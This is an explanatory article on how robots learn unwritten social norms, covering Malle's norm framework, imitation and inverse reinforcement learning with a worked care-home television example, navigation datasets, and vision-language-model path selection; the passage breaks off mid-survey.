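# How Robots Learn Unwritten Social Norms and Repair Violations of Them

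## What an unwritten norm is and what a robot must learn about it

Social norms are the informal rules that govern behaviour in a group, such as joining the back of a queue or lowering one's voice in a library. People learn them mostly by living among others who follow them, and they expect newcomers to do the same. Robots now work in hospitals, in shops and on public pavements, where people expect them to follow many of these norms. Researchers in robotics, psychology and machine learning study how a machine could learn them. They call this ability *normative competence*, which means working out from interaction which norms a community enforces and acting on them.

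Suppose a delivery robot in a care home has a parcel for a resident sitting by the far window of the common room. Six other residents sit in a half circle watching television, and the shortest path runs between them and the screen. The floor there is clear and the robot moves slowly, so it can take this path without touching anyone. It delivers the parcel, but it blocks the six residents' view and annoys them. Nobody in the home ever wrote down that one walks behind the chairs, though a new care assistant would probably have learned it within a day. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a similar setting, in which a new employee has to find out where to walk without disturbing residents, when one may change the channel and how people line up for snacks. A care robot can face the same task.

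Roboticists know about this gap. *A Toolkit to Generate Social Navigation Datasets* (Baghel and colleagues, 2020) lists entering the area between a person and an object they are using, such as a computer screen, among the behaviours a robot should avoid. *A Survey on Human-aware Robot Navigation* (2021) calls the place where people carry out an activity an "activity space", which a passing robot should ideally not cross and should never block. A programmer can write this one rule in by hand, but the number and variety of other rules make it hard to do the same for all of them.

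### The parts of a norm

The psychologist Bertram Malle and two co-authors supplied the definition that much of this work relies on. For Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, a norm is an instruction to perform, or not to perform, a certain action in a certain context, provided that enough members of a community do follow the instruction and demand of one another that they follow it. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, put the same idea in symbols:

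N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

S is the community, here the residents and staff of one home. C is the context, here people watching television. A is the action, passing between them and the screen. D marks the action as something to do or avoid, and its subscript f gives the force of the demand, on a scale from −1 for the strongest prohibition through 0 for a permission to +1 for the strongest prescription. P is the prevalence, the extent to which the community obeys the norm.

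A norm's force matters because norms can conflict. Malle found in *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* that people largely agree on how to rank expressions of prohibition from "frowned upon" up to "forbidden". Blocking a television for a few seconds is presumably near the mild end. If the resident by the window is choking, the robot should drive straight across in front of the television, but it would have no basis for doing so if it stored only "allowed" and "not allowed".

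Under the 2019 analysis, an agent complies with a norm only if it acts as it does because it knows that others follow and demand the behaviour. Suppose the robot goes round the chairs because its wheels slip on the rug in front of the television. Its behaviour is correct, but it has learned nothing about the norm, and it will drive between the chairs and the television once someone removes the rug.

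The definition deliberately leaves out sanctions, which are responses that mark an act as unacceptable, from a frown to exclusion from the group. Violations often draw sanctions, but Malle and colleagues argue that a community could maintain a norm without ever having needed to sanction anyone. Li and colleagues instead define a norm as a public classification of behaviour backed by observable sanctions. In a home where everybody already walks behind the chairs, a robot might wait months for a reprimand to learn from. The definition without sanctions covers that home too, which is a good reason to prefer it.

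### Habits, preferences, safety constraints and laws

Most of the residents watch the four o'clock quiz, but nobody minds if one of them stays in her room. Watching the quiz is a habit, which is something many people do, each for their own reasons. *Diagnosing Norms*, a chapter by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, gives the example of umbrellas, which people put up in the rain whatever their neighbours do. *Social Norms* (2011), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the similar example of brushing teeth in the morning.

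One woman in the half circle dislikes having the robot pass close behind her chair and asks it to keep its distance. The robot should probably oblige, but she has expressed only a personal preference. Even a widespread preference may not be a norm. Malle and colleagues give the example of putting milk in coffee, which plenty of people do without demanding it of anyone else. Queuing for the coffee, by contrast, is a norm, and people do demand it of others.

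The robot also has to slow down near walking frames and stay off the television cable. These are safety constraints, which hold because ignoring them can hurt people or damage equipment, whether or not anyone in the home has thought about them. The robot satisfied all of them when it went through the gap. Ordinary collision avoidance, however good, cannot produce considerate behaviour, because the act that annoys people is physically possible and safe. Li and colleagues built their simulated communities around this separation between what is possible and what is permitted. An act that breaks the norm still works there, so a newcomer cannot tell what is permitted by testing which moves succeed.

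A fire regulation that keeps the common-room exit clear is a law, which an authority issued in writing and can amend from a given date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Ryan Muldoon's argument that, by contrast, nobody has a simple way to change a social norm on purpose. The manager of the home could put up a sign asking people to walk behind the chairs, and that would help a robot that can read. But the sign would not be the norm, which existed before it. If everyone ignored the sign, the written rule would remain but there would be no norm.

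Values are broader than any of these. Consideration for others is a value that plausibly underlies the rule about the television, but it applies to thousands of situations, and a robot cannot work out where to drive from it alone. The border between social and moral norms is much less clear. The handbook chapter *Norms* (2025) holds that one can hardly separate the two without first adopting a particular theory, but the robot in the common room does not need the distinction.

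### What people do and what they demand

The definition contains two conditions that a robot can easily confuse. One concerns what people do (prevalence), and the other concerns what they require of each other (normative demand). The two usually go together, since people tend to obey strong demands, but not always. Suppose the care assistants, always in a hurry, cut in front of the television several times a day, and the residents grumble every time. A robot that only counted routes would conclude that crossing is fine. Similarly, Malle and colleagues note that when a norm is fading, strong demand sometimes lingers after compliance has begun to fall.

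Behaviour offers some clues about which actions are norms. Visitors to a beach in summer buy ice cream and queue to get it, but only the queueing is a norm. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* explains how an observer might tell. People queue in a very uniform way, while they eat their ice cream in all sorts of ways. Queueing also goes against what each person would prefer, which is to order on arrival. And if someone pushes in, the others scold him, which is nearly conclusive evidence of a norm.

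Prohibitions are harder to learn because people who comply with them leave nothing to observe. A robot that watches the strip of floor in front of the television for a week may record no crossings. That record fits a norm against crossing, but it fits equally well if nobody had a reason to walk there.

Asking people about a norm helps, but their answers can also mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Bicchieri's account, in which people follow a social norm when they expect others to follow it and believe that others think it ought to be followed. Both beliefs are about other people and can be wrong. In a 1972 survey, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet they estimated that only half of other landlords would be. A robot that asks one resident what is acceptable in the common room gets that resident's guess about what the others accept.

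### Why nobody can write the list

An engineer would find it hard to write out all the rules with the staff, partly because there are so many. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reading the Room* that almost every act in a human group counts as either acceptable or unacceptable, including the many acts that people are free to do.

Norms also depend on the setting, so a list of norms for a library would be of little use at a beach. In *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021) showed 119 people pictures of everyday scenes, four per person from a set of eight. Participants had up to a minute per scene to type what one is supposed to do there, allowed to do, or not allowed to do. The researchers then took the ten most common answers of each type for each scene. They found that 87.5% of the 80 prescriptions appeared in only one scene,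 as did 48.8% of the 80 prohibitions. They had chosen very different scenes, including a cave, a boardroom and a jogging path, so two rooms in the same care home would probably share more norms.

The same experiment suggests that interviews about norms can miss prohibitions. People came up with fewer prohibitions than prescriptions, an average of 4.95 against 6.37, and agreed on them less. Malle and colleagues suggest that a prohibition comes to mind only when somebody considers the forbidden act. The care-home staff may well forget to mention that a robot shouldn't park in front of the television, because none of them has ever pictured one doing so.

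Context includes the type of room, the time of day, the event, who is present and in what role, and the robot's own role. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) adds culture and differences between individuals. It also matters whether objects are in use, since the gap between a viewer and a television is ordinary floor when the television is off. In Malle and colleagues' example, a nurse-assistant robot starts with the norm of being quiet in a patient's room. Later it learns to answer when the patient asks a question and to announce itself when it brings medication. These later norms seem to contradict the first until one splits "in a patient's room" into finer contexts, and there is no obvious point at which to stop splitting.

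Norms also differ between societies and change over time. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 15 behaviours in 10 situations, such as singing in a library or eating on a bus. In the 26 societies that also had ratings from twenty years earlier, norms had become more permissive overall, but stricter for the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviours. The participants were young (27 on average) and more than half were students, so the levels of permissiveness they reported may not hold in a care home. The change over time matters most for a robot, because a list of norms that was right at installation can go out of date while the robot is still in use.

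Many norms are arbitrary. So-called silly rules, such as dress codes and greeting rituals, do not directly affect anyone's welfare, yet communities enforce them as seriously as rules that prevent harm. If the residents of one home never take the chair nearest the door before supper, a robot cannot work out that rule from general reasoning about comfort or safety.

A norm of this last kind, specific to one community and impossible for an outsider to know in advance, is a *local norm*. Local norms are harder to discover than to follow. Li and colleagues placed AI models in simulated communities with hidden arbitrary norms and measured *joint success*, the share of trials in which the model finished its task without violating a norm. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 44.0% when it had to discover the norm and 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm. Claude Opus 5, the best model they tested, reached 55.3%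 when it had to discover the norm.

Malle and colleagues propose a compromise in which the robot starts with a set of norms for its role and community, then corrects and extends that set as it works.

### The machinery

An *embodied agent* is a robot that perceives and acts in a physical space, or a program that does so in a simulated one. *NormAct* (2026) tests simulated agents. Each agent gets a first-person view and an ordinary goal, but is not told the norm that applies, such as one about queueing or giving way.

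The care-home robot uses several components to turn what its camera records into movement. A *vision-language model*, trained on images and text, can describe the scene in words ("six people are watching television") and reason about it. A *planner* turns the goal and the current observation into a sequence of actions. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state the robot may be in. Engineers can write a policy by hand or have the robot learn one from *demonstrations*, which are recorded examples of a person, or a robot under a person's control, doing the task.

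Another common way to obtain a policy is to have the agent maximise its total score under a *reward function*, a rule that scores each state or action. Suppose the robot earns 100 points for a delivery and loses one point per second. Driving through the gap takes 10 seconds and scores 90, while going round takes 18 seconds and scores 82, so the robot drives through the gap and blocks the television. A designer who knows the norm can subtract points for crossing while people are watching, and any penalty above 8 points will make the robot go round.

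That fix works for one norm, but it loses information. Malle and colleagues point out that an ordinary reward function does not distinguish one person's preferences from a community's norms. Say the robot loses 10 points for crossing in front of the screen and 10 for passing close behind the woman who dislikes it. Neither penalty includes a record of who made the demand, so when she moves out, the robot has no basis for dropping only hers. They propose the reverse, treating efficiency itself as one more norm, a mild prescription with a force of perhaps 0.3, which the planner weighs against the rest. The robot would lose reward for violations but gain none for compliance, since otherwise it could collect endless reward for all the prohibitions it happens not to be breaking. The 2020 paper sketches this design and leaves the full test for later.

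The robot could learn the television norm by copying people who walk behind the chairs, drawing on what a vision-language model has learned from text, taking instruction and correction from the staff, or watching whom the residents scold. Whichever method it uses, it will sometimes learn the wrong thing and drive through the gap. When the residents react, the robot has to recognize that its path annoyed them rather than, for example, the parcel. It must then revise what it learned and deal with the six people it annoyed.

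## Learning norms from demonstrations

The care-home robot can learn the television norm most directly by copying the people who already walk behind the chairs. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains why demonstrating a task can be easier and safer than writing a reward function for it. Designers find it hard to put their preferences into a reward function, and a robot may exploit a badly written one in ways they never intended.

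A robot can use demonstrations to predict what a person would do next, or it can try to work out what the person was seeking and avoiding.

### Copying actions

*Behaviour cloning* treats imitation as prediction. Engineers record pairs of observations and actions, for example a camera image of the common room and the speed and steering angle that a human operator chose at that moment. They then adjust the parameters θ of a policy π to minimise

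L(θ) = −Σ log π_θ(a_i | o_i)

where o_i is the i-th observation and a_i is the action the operator took. The loss falls as the policy gives the recorded actions more probability. Nothing in the formula refers to televisions or norms. If the operators steered behind the chairs whenever the image showed seated people and a lit screen, a well-trained policy will do so too.

Small errors can compound. Suppose the robot turns slightly late and ends up half a metre nearer the television than any operator ever was. It has no recorded action for that view, so its next action is closer to a guess and may take it further off course. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, calls this policy-induced distribution shift, because the policy's own mistakes change the observations it receives. Researchers have known about these compounding errors for decades, and *Learning When to Stop* (2026) cites work on them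 from 1988 and 2010.

The problem is probably worse for norms than for tasks like grasping a cup, because in many unfamiliar states the robot is already violating the norm. People who follow the television norm don't stand in front of the screen, so no recording shows how to move out of the way politely. *Learning When to Stop* proposes that a policy should abstain when its surroundings no longer behave as they did in the demonstrations. That makes sense for many dangers, but a robot that stops in front of the television keeps blocking the screen.

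*Physical AI* is more optimistic about imitation in general. It notes that learning from human demonstrations has solved tasks on which the competing reinforcement-learning methods failed, and it attributes failures to problems such as poor data coverage rather than to the method. It also recommends testing a policy on whole tasks, since a low prediction loss doesn't guarantee steady progress towards the goal.

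### Who recorded the demonstrations, and of what

SCAND, a 2022 dataset, contains recordings of robots that people steered by remote control around the campus of the University of Texas at Austin. Such recordings take a lot of work, and it is unclear how pedestrians' reactions change when an operator walks behind the robot. In *Toward Human-Like Social Robot Navigation*, Nguyen, Nazeri and colleagues (2023) put the sensors on people instead. Their dataset, MuSoHu, contains about 20 hours of recordings, covering about 100 km, from 13 people who walked in and around Washington DC wearing a helmet with a laser scanner and cameras.

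As a proof of concept, Nguyen and colleagues trained a behaviour-cloning policy on ten of these walks and ran it on a wheeled vehicle and a four-legged robot. Both robots avoided obstacles. This result is useful evidence about collision avoidance but little evidence about norms, which the dataset's labels suggest would be harder to learn. The labels mark 94 times when the walker passed a group in conversation, 50 when they cut across a stationary queue, and only 5 when they waited in line. Crossing a queue to get down a corridor is often fine, but a robot trained on these walks would have ten times as many examples of walking through queues as of joining them.

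*ACME* (Marpally, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest collection so far, with 29.35 hours of recordings from seven kinds of robot at eight sites in five countries. Marpally and colleagues wanted this variety because norms of movement vary between places. People tend to keep right in the United States, Spain and Germany but left in Singapore, Japan and India, so a robot that always keeps to the same side of a corridor will look rude in some countries. Operators chose a destination in advance, and at four of the sites they could make the robot say "Excuse me" or "Please give way".

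ACME has 328 labels for queues, though the label describes a robot moving across the line. Seven of its eight sites are university campuses and the other is a science museum, so a robot could learn only a little from the data about what people expect in a care home. The operators also discarded a recording if, for example, a pedestrian came over to talk to them. This is sensible for collecting clean navigation data, but it presumably also removes moments when a bystander comes over to complain.

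### Inferring what people avoid

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from the same kind of recordings and looks for a reward function that would explain the behavior in them. This helps when the setting changes. A robot that has learned that blocking the screen lowers the reward can plan a new route after someone rearranges the chairs, while a cloned policy has only examples from the old layout.

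Many reward functions explain any given behaviour. One of them scores everything zero, so every path is equally good. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) proposed a way to handle this problem that researchers still use.

Their method first describes each path by a list of *features*, f(path), such as its length and whether it blocks the screen. It assumes that the reward of a path is a weighted sum of its features, R(path) = θ · f(path), where the weights θ are unknown. It then assumes that people choose paths with probability

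P(path) = exp(R(path)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(R) over all the available paths, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Two paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. People therefore mostly take good paths but sometimes take worse ones, which means that one careless visitor does not wreck the calculation. Many distributions over paths would match the demonstrators' average features. This one has the highest entropy among them, meaning that it builds in no preferences beyond what the match requires.

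The last step is to find the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The slope of the log-probability turns out to be very simple, and gives the update

θ ← θ + η (f_demonstrated − f_expected)

where η is a small step size, f_demonstrated is the average of the features over the recorded paths, and f_expected is the average that the current weights predict. If the weights predict that people will block the screen more often than they really do, the update makes blocking more costly. It stops changing the weights once the two averages agree.

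Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in and around Pittsburgh. They described each route with 22 features, such as miles of each type of road and the number of left turns, and predicted the routes of 7,403 trips held out from training. The predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. This modest gain shows that the method can learn preferences other than speed without anyone asking the drivers about them.

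### The television in numbers

We can apply the method to the common room with invented numbers. Taking the 6 m front path blocks the screen, while taking the 10 m back path does not. Nine out of ten people crossing the room take the back path. Assume a penalty of 0.5 per metre walked, and let w be the unknown penalty for blocking the screen.

| Path | Length | Blocks the screen? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
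| Front | 6 m | Yes | −3 − w |
| Back | 10 m | No | −5 |

Z cancels when one probability is divided by the other, which leaves

P(back) / P(front) = exp(−5 + 3 + w) = exp(w − 2)

The observed ratio is 9 to 1, so ln 9 = w − 2, and w is about 4.2.

The update rule reaches the same answer step by step. With w, the penalty for blocking, at zero, the model predicts that 88% of people will take the shorter front path, when only 10% do. The gap is 0.78, so with a step size of 1, w rises to 0.78. The predicted share then drops to 77%, which is still far too high, so w rises again. It settles at 4.2, where the predicted share is 10%.

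In this example, blocking the screen is therefore as bad as walking an extra 8.4 m. A robot that minimises the total penalty would go round the back when the detour adds less than 8.4 m and cut across when it adds more.

The estimated penalty for blocking depends on the assumed penalty for walking. If the walking penalty is 1 per metre instead of 0.5, the same observations give a blocking penalty of 6.2. The robot can determine the walking penalty by also watching the room when the television is off. If 88% of people then take the front path, 0.5 per metre is about right.

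A harder problem arises when two features always occur together. Suppose the television cable runs across the floor in front of the screen, so that everyone who takes the front path also steps over it. Let v be the cost of crossing the cable. The reward of the front path is now −3 − w − v, and the same algebra gives

w + v = 4.2

and nothing more. The people may care only about the screen (w = 4.2, v = 0), only about the cable (w = 0, v = 4.2), or about both. More observations of the same room will pin down the sum more precisely without separating its parts. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the general point that many sets of weights lead to behaviour with the same expected feature counts. The maximum-entropy principle selects one distribution over paths, but here every split of the 4.2 produces exactly that distribution.

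If both costs start at zero, the update rule raises them equally, to 2.1 each. This equal split comes entirely from the starting point, so it is not a finding about the residents.

The split matters once somebody moves the cable behind the chairs. With penalties of 2.1 each, the front path now totals 3 + 2.1 = 5.1 and the back path totals 5 + 2.1 = 7.1, so the robot drives in front of the screen. If it had assigned the whole 4.2 to blocking the screen, the front path would total 7.2 and the back path 5, and it would have gone round the back. The robot has confused a safety constraint with a social norm because its original observations did not distinguish them. It needs to observe people in a room where only one of the two applies, or ask somebody.

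### Giving way at a doorway

Real scenes have too many features to list by hand. A later version of the method, maximum-entropy deep inverse reinforcement learning (MEDIRL), replaces the weighted sum with a neural network, which can assign a reward to every spot on a map. In *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kathuria, Liu and colleagues (2025) used MEDIRL to teach a simulated robot to yield at a narrow doorway.

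A simulated person approaches the doorway from the other side and never backs off, so the robot has to get out of the way. Kathuria and colleagues collected only 15 demonstrations from human experts, covering seven combinations of start and goal positions. They expanded this set by adding six random starting points near each original one. They also marked the places where the expert stood still for a few seconds, so that the robot could learn to wait. The network received a top-down image of the room, the past paths of the robot and the person, the person's speed and heading, and the robot's goal. The added data had left isolated spots of high reward where the robot could get stuck, so an extra term in the training loss smoothed the reward map.

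Kathuria and colleagues compared their robot with three others in 13 new episodes in the same scene, running each episode five times. The first combined a shortest-path planner with ORCA, a standard collision-avoidance method, and got stuck facing the person in 10 of the 13 episodes. The second used ORCA with a hand-written rule that sent the robot back to its starting point after about 10 seconds of deadlock. It succeeded in about 82% of runs, as did the third, which used plain MEDIRL. Kathuria and colleagues' version succeeded in about 92%. In the episodes that could end in deadlock, the hand-written rule also added about 20 seconds to the person's time and about 30 to the robot's.

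The robot with the hand-written rule also yields, but it lacks a good place to wait. In two of the episodes, its starting point was in the person's way, so retreating there did not help. The robot that learned from the experts knew where to wait and when to set off again, which would be tedious to write as rules for every doorway.

The evidence is limited. With 65 runs per method, a gap of ten percentage points is six or seven runs, and every run took place in one simulated room with one simulated person. Kathuria and colleagues measured success and time but did not ask anyone whether the robot seemed polite. They also say that their method relies heavily on good demonstrations and that the quality of a demonstration is hard to quantify.

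### SocialNav: seven million samples

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SocialNav*, took the opposite approach to data. Their robot controller has a vision-language model that interprets the scene and a second network, the "action expert", that turns the interpretation into the next few points on the robot's path. They trained it on about 7 million samples:

- 2.0 million paths that they reconstructed from internet videos of people exploring cities
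- 1.7 million paths from simulated scenes
- 340,000 paths from real robots, including those in SCAND
- 1.2 million images on which annotators had outlined where people may walk
- 825,000 written explanations of navigation decisions, which another AI model produced
- 1 million general questions and answers about images.

To counter the drift that occurs in behaviour cloning, Guo and colleagues started some of the simulated paths to one side of the correct route, facing 45 to 90 degrees away from it, and had them rejoin the route five metres ahead. These paths give the policy examples of recovering from errors that careful demonstrators would never make.

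Training had three stages. In the first, the whole system learned by imitation from the videos and simulations, together with the outlined images, explanations and questions. In the second, Guo and colleagues froze the vision-language model and tuned the action expert on the real-robot paths. In the third, they used reinforcement learning in a simulated city, where the action expert tried out paths and received a reward with four terms. The social term is

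R_social = 2σ((d_robot − d_expert) / 0.5)

where d_robot is the robot's average distance from the nearest area marked non-traversable, d_expert is the same average for a demonstrated path, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A robot that keeps the same distance as the expert earns 1, and one that keeps well clear earns nearly 2. The other three terms reward staying close to the expert's path, moving in even steps, and making progress.

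Guo and colleagues then tested the system on a simulated four-legged robot in nine new scenes (parks, streets, offices and a campus), with 20 trips in each. A trip succeeded if the robot got within 3 m of its goal with fewer than three collisions. They measured compliance as the share of the robot's travel distance that was inside areas where people may walk, and counted failed trips as zero.

| System | Success (%) | Compliance (%) |
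|---|---|---|
| CityWalker, the best earlier method | 47.8 | 36.1 |
| SocialNav*, imitation of real-robot paths only | 65.0 | 58.0 |
| … plus internet video | 76.7 | 62.9 |
| … plus simulated paths | 82.2 | 69.8 |
| … plus outlined images, explanations and questions | 84.4 | 78.2 |
| … plus reinforcement learning (full SocialNav) | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| Full SocialNav without the social reward term | 84.7 | 61.4 |

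SocialNav succeeded 86.1% of the time, against 47.8% for the system it is mainly compared with, but the two differ in both design and training data. The starred variant, which helps separate these effects, has SocialNav's design but was trained only to imitate the 340,000 real-robot paths, with no video, simulation or reinforcement learning. Three older systems that Guo and colleagues retrained on the same paths succeeded between 41.1% and 45.6% of the time. So roughly half of SocialNav's lead comes from its design, including whatever its vision-language model gained from earlier training, and the rest from the additional data and training.

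Failed trips lower the compliance scores, which are 82.5 for SocialNav and 36.1 for CityWalker. Dividing compliance by success gives the compliance on successful trips alone, about 96% for SocialNav and 76% for CityWalker. SocialNav is still clearly better, but by much less than the raw scores suggest.

Guo and colleagues argue that behaviour cloning cannot capture the causes behind proper conduct but reinforcement learning can. Their table only partly supports this. Imitation with all the data already reached 78.2% compliance, and reinforcement learning added 4.3 points. Without the social term, reinforcement learning lowered compliance to 61.4% because the robot learned to take shortcuts. Without the images, explanations and questions, compliance was only 69.8% before reinforcement learning and 68.1% after it. Optimising a reward evidently helps only to the extent that the reward and the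 data already contain the norm.

SocialNav completed 51 of 60 trips on a real four-legged robot at a street crossing, an office park and a shopping mall, while CityWalker completed 37. Guo and colleagues reported success for these trips but did not report compliance with social norms.

All of these compliance figures measure only whether a robot stays where it is allowed to go, which is one part of etiquette. The map behind them marks lawns, flower beds and traffic lanes as off limits, and a robot that keeps off them is better behaved than one that doesn't. But the map doesn't show what people are doing. Indoors, the annotators counted every area without an obstacle as traversable, so the delivery robot would score 100% if it crossed between the residents and their television, even though it would annoy all six of them. It might even earn a higher social reward than a robot that went behind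 the chairs, if the gap in front of the screen is wider than the passage behind them. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that future rewards should cover a broader range of conventions, and they suggest having a vision-language model supply them in place of hand-written rules.

### What demonstrations leave out

People who follow a norm rarely demonstrate the act it forbids, but a robot can still learn from the act's absence if it knows what people would otherwise have done. In the television example, if blocking the screen didn't matter, 88% of people would take the front path, and the chance of ten in a row going round the back would be less than one in a billion. A robot that saw this could safely conclude that something was keeping people off the front path. Researchers call this *constraint inference*, and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026)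 builds on the same maximum-entropy formula.

An empty strip of floor can therefore be good evidence of a norm if people had a reason to cross it. But if a robot using constraint inference treats the constraint as absolute, a single care assistant hurrying across the strip contradicts it. The robot also still can't tell whether people were avoiding the screen or the cable.

Demonstrations also don't show why people act as they do. Suppose that most people go behind the chairs because the tea trolley stands there. The robot would observe the same 9 out of 10 and compute the same cost of 4.2 for blocking the screen, even though nobody had demanded that the screen be kept clear, because inverse reinforcement learning measures only what people do. If the robot also copied the pause at the trolley, this would be *over-imitation*, which means copying behaviour that is neither required by a norm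 nor useful for the task.

The choice of features limits what the robot can learn. Yildirim, Suzer and Ugur (2024), in *Learning Early Social Maneuvers for Enhanced Social Navigation*, argue that inverse reinforcement learning only moves the designer's assumptions from the reward to the features. If nobody gives the robot a feature for blocking a screen, and it has no other way to represent it, the robot cannot learn to avoid blocking one. The researchers would rather have the robot learn directly from raw sensor data, but the system they describe is still under development.

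*HumAIN* (2026) offers a more specific remedy. During training, a "teacher" model receives the body pose, position and facing direction of nearby people while it learns to predict paths. The robot's own model then learns to recover these cues from its ordinary visual input. This seems promising for the common room, where the norm depends on six people facing the same way. However, the teacher still learns from the paths people took, so it could learn the wrong meaning for a relevant cue.

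A further problem is that robots differ from the people whose demonstrations they learn from. Nguyen and colleagues note that a walking person's head bobs up and down and that their helmet sits higher than most robots' sensors. Baghi and Dudek (2021), in *Sample Efficient Social Navigation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided part of this mismatch by learning only from pedestrians' positions in overhead recordings, without needing to know their actions. For training, they replaced one recorded pedestrian with a simulated robot. The other pedestrians kept to their recorded paths, so they could not step aside or stop and stare, as real people might with a robot.

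Differences in what robots and people are allowed to do are harder to deal with than differences in their bodies. A care assistant may enter a bedroom after a quick knock, and residents may forgive her for crossing in front of the television because she is on her way to help somebody. A robot that copies her route perfectly may still break a norm, because the residents may allow it less than they allow her. Marpally and colleagues make a similar point about different kinds of robot: behaviour that seems fine from a vacuum cleaner in a wide corridor may seem obstructive from a robot dog on a crowded walkway. More recordings of care assistants would not help with this. The robot needs demonstrations in which someone steers a robot in acceptable ways, or feedback from people, who could, for instance, compare pairs of paths and choose the better one.

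Schaible, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue that most learned navigation policies have a single style of behaviour that nobody can change once the robot is running. Their planner, *SoGuDiff*, lets an operator set how closely the robot passes people, which side it yields to and how much it defers to groups. Varying one of these settings produced better trade-offs than every fixed-behaviour configuration they compared it with. A care home could use such settings to make a robot trained on a university campus keep a greater distance from residents. The staff would still have to know which settings the residents prefer, and a rule particular to one home, such as leaving the chair by the door empty before supper, would need a setting that the planner does not have.

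## Using the norm knowledge already in language and vision-language models

A robot may not need to learn the television norm from people's behaviour. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, which surely includes complaints about people who stand in front of the screen. If someone asks a current model whether this is rude, it will almost certainly answer yes. A vision-language model can also recognise the chairs, the television and the six people looking at it.

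The models output this knowledge as words, but a robot needs speeds and steering angles. Researchers have tried several ways to convert the words into these commands.

### From camera image to chosen path

Fang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *From Obstacles to Etiquette*, built a system for Spot, a four-legged robot. Conventional software works out which paths are physically possible, and a vision-language model then picks the most considerate one. The system works in five steps:

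1. **Find the people.** A detector marks each person in the camera image. Laser-scanner readings that fall on a person give the distance, and tracking over the last 40 frames gives the speed.
2. **Predict their movements.** A neural network generates 20 samples of how the people might move over the next 2.4 seconds. The system adds these to a map of the obstacles, so that places where someone is likely to be become costly to cross.
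3. **Generate candidate paths.** An ordinary search would return only the shortest path. The system therefore scatters intermediate points between the robot and its goal, finds a path through each, and groups similar paths until three to six are left.
4. **Ask the model.** The system draws the candidates on the camera image as numbered lines. The model describes each line in a sentence, chooses a number and gives a reason.
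5. **Move.** The robot has moved on by the time the answer arrives, so the system follows whichever of its newest candidates is closest to the chosen path. A collision-avoidance controller sets the speed.

In the common room, line 1 might pass in front of the television and line 2 behind the chairs. The model only has to answer "2". But it can choose only from the paths drawn in the image. Their intermediate points all lie in a rectangle of fixed width that points towards the goal, so if the passage behind the chairs is outside it, the considerate path is not drawn.

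GPT-4o made good choices but was too slow to steer a robot. Fang, Xiao and colleagues therefore had it choose paths in 4,851 images from SCAND, the campus recordings described earlier, and trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5 7B, to make the same choices. The prompt specified a path that follows "common social conventions that most people obey daily". The robot's social behavior therefore comes mostly from GPT-4o, and the people who steered the robots in SCAND contributed only the scenes.

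The researchers staged four situations, three times each, in which the robot had to get past a worker on a ladder, two people talking as they walked, someone taking a photograph, or a queue at a vending machine. The robot never entered the zones the researchers had marked off limits, such as the space between the photographer and the subject. ViNT, a navigation model trained on several datasets including SCAND, spent an average of 12.3 seconds in the zone around the ladder. The two systems differ in many ways, but the comparison suggests GPT-4o's choices can teach a robot things that the recorded paths alone do not.

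There were only twelve runs, and the researchers told the people in them where to stand or walk. They did not ask them whether the robot seemed polite. Some of the good behaviour also came from the motion prediction, which left the model fewer rude paths to reject. In a separate test, 39% of the candidate paths cut through a group when the system made no predictions, compared with 9% when it predicted 2.4 seconds ahead.

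The model also receives only the current camera frame. Fang, Xiao and colleagues note that it can miss a long queue that extends out of view. A robot that enters the common room facing away from the television could miss it in the same way.

### What the model passes to the planner

*Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao, 2026) surveys the alternatives and sorts them by what the model outputs. The model can choose among proposals, as above, or produce a cost, a searchable map, an intermediate guide such as a set of waypoints, or the action itself.

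**A cost.** In VLM-Social-Nav, the model looks at the scene and recommends a movement. The system turns this recommendation into a social cost and adds it to the planner's other costs:

C = λ_g C_goal + λ_o C_obstacle + λ_s C_social

Each λ is a weight. As in the earlier reward example, the penalty for blocking the screen has to outweigh the extra time the detour takes. The model may classify blocking the screen as rude, but an engineer still has to decide how large the penalty should be. When the model chooses between whole paths, it makes this trade-off itself, so the engineer doesn't have to set a weight but also has none to adjust if the residents complain.

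Fang, Xiao and colleagues ran their own version of VLM-Social-Nav in the same four situations. It did almost as well as their system at the ladder, but in the walking and queuing scenes it failed to reach the goal within 90 seconds. To find out why, they showed their own model only the first 1.2 metres of each path. Its choices then matched the direction VLM-Social-Nav had taken in 33 of 37 cases. The two systems probably had similar knowledge of etiquette, and the difference was that theirs was shown where each path led.

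GSON, another system in the comparison, uses a vision-language model to label which people belong together, and its planner then avoids the group. This works well for many groups that are standing still. But the worker on the ladder was alone, and GSON spent 8.3 seconds in the danger zone. GSON would probably have trouble in the common room too. Labeling the six people as a group would stop the robot from driving between their chairs, but the space between them and the television is outside the group.

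VLMaps attaches features from a vision-language model to a three-dimensional map, so that a robot can look up "television" or "sofa". The map still contains the television when the camera is facing the other way. Cai and colleagues point out that such maps need to handle moving people and objects better.

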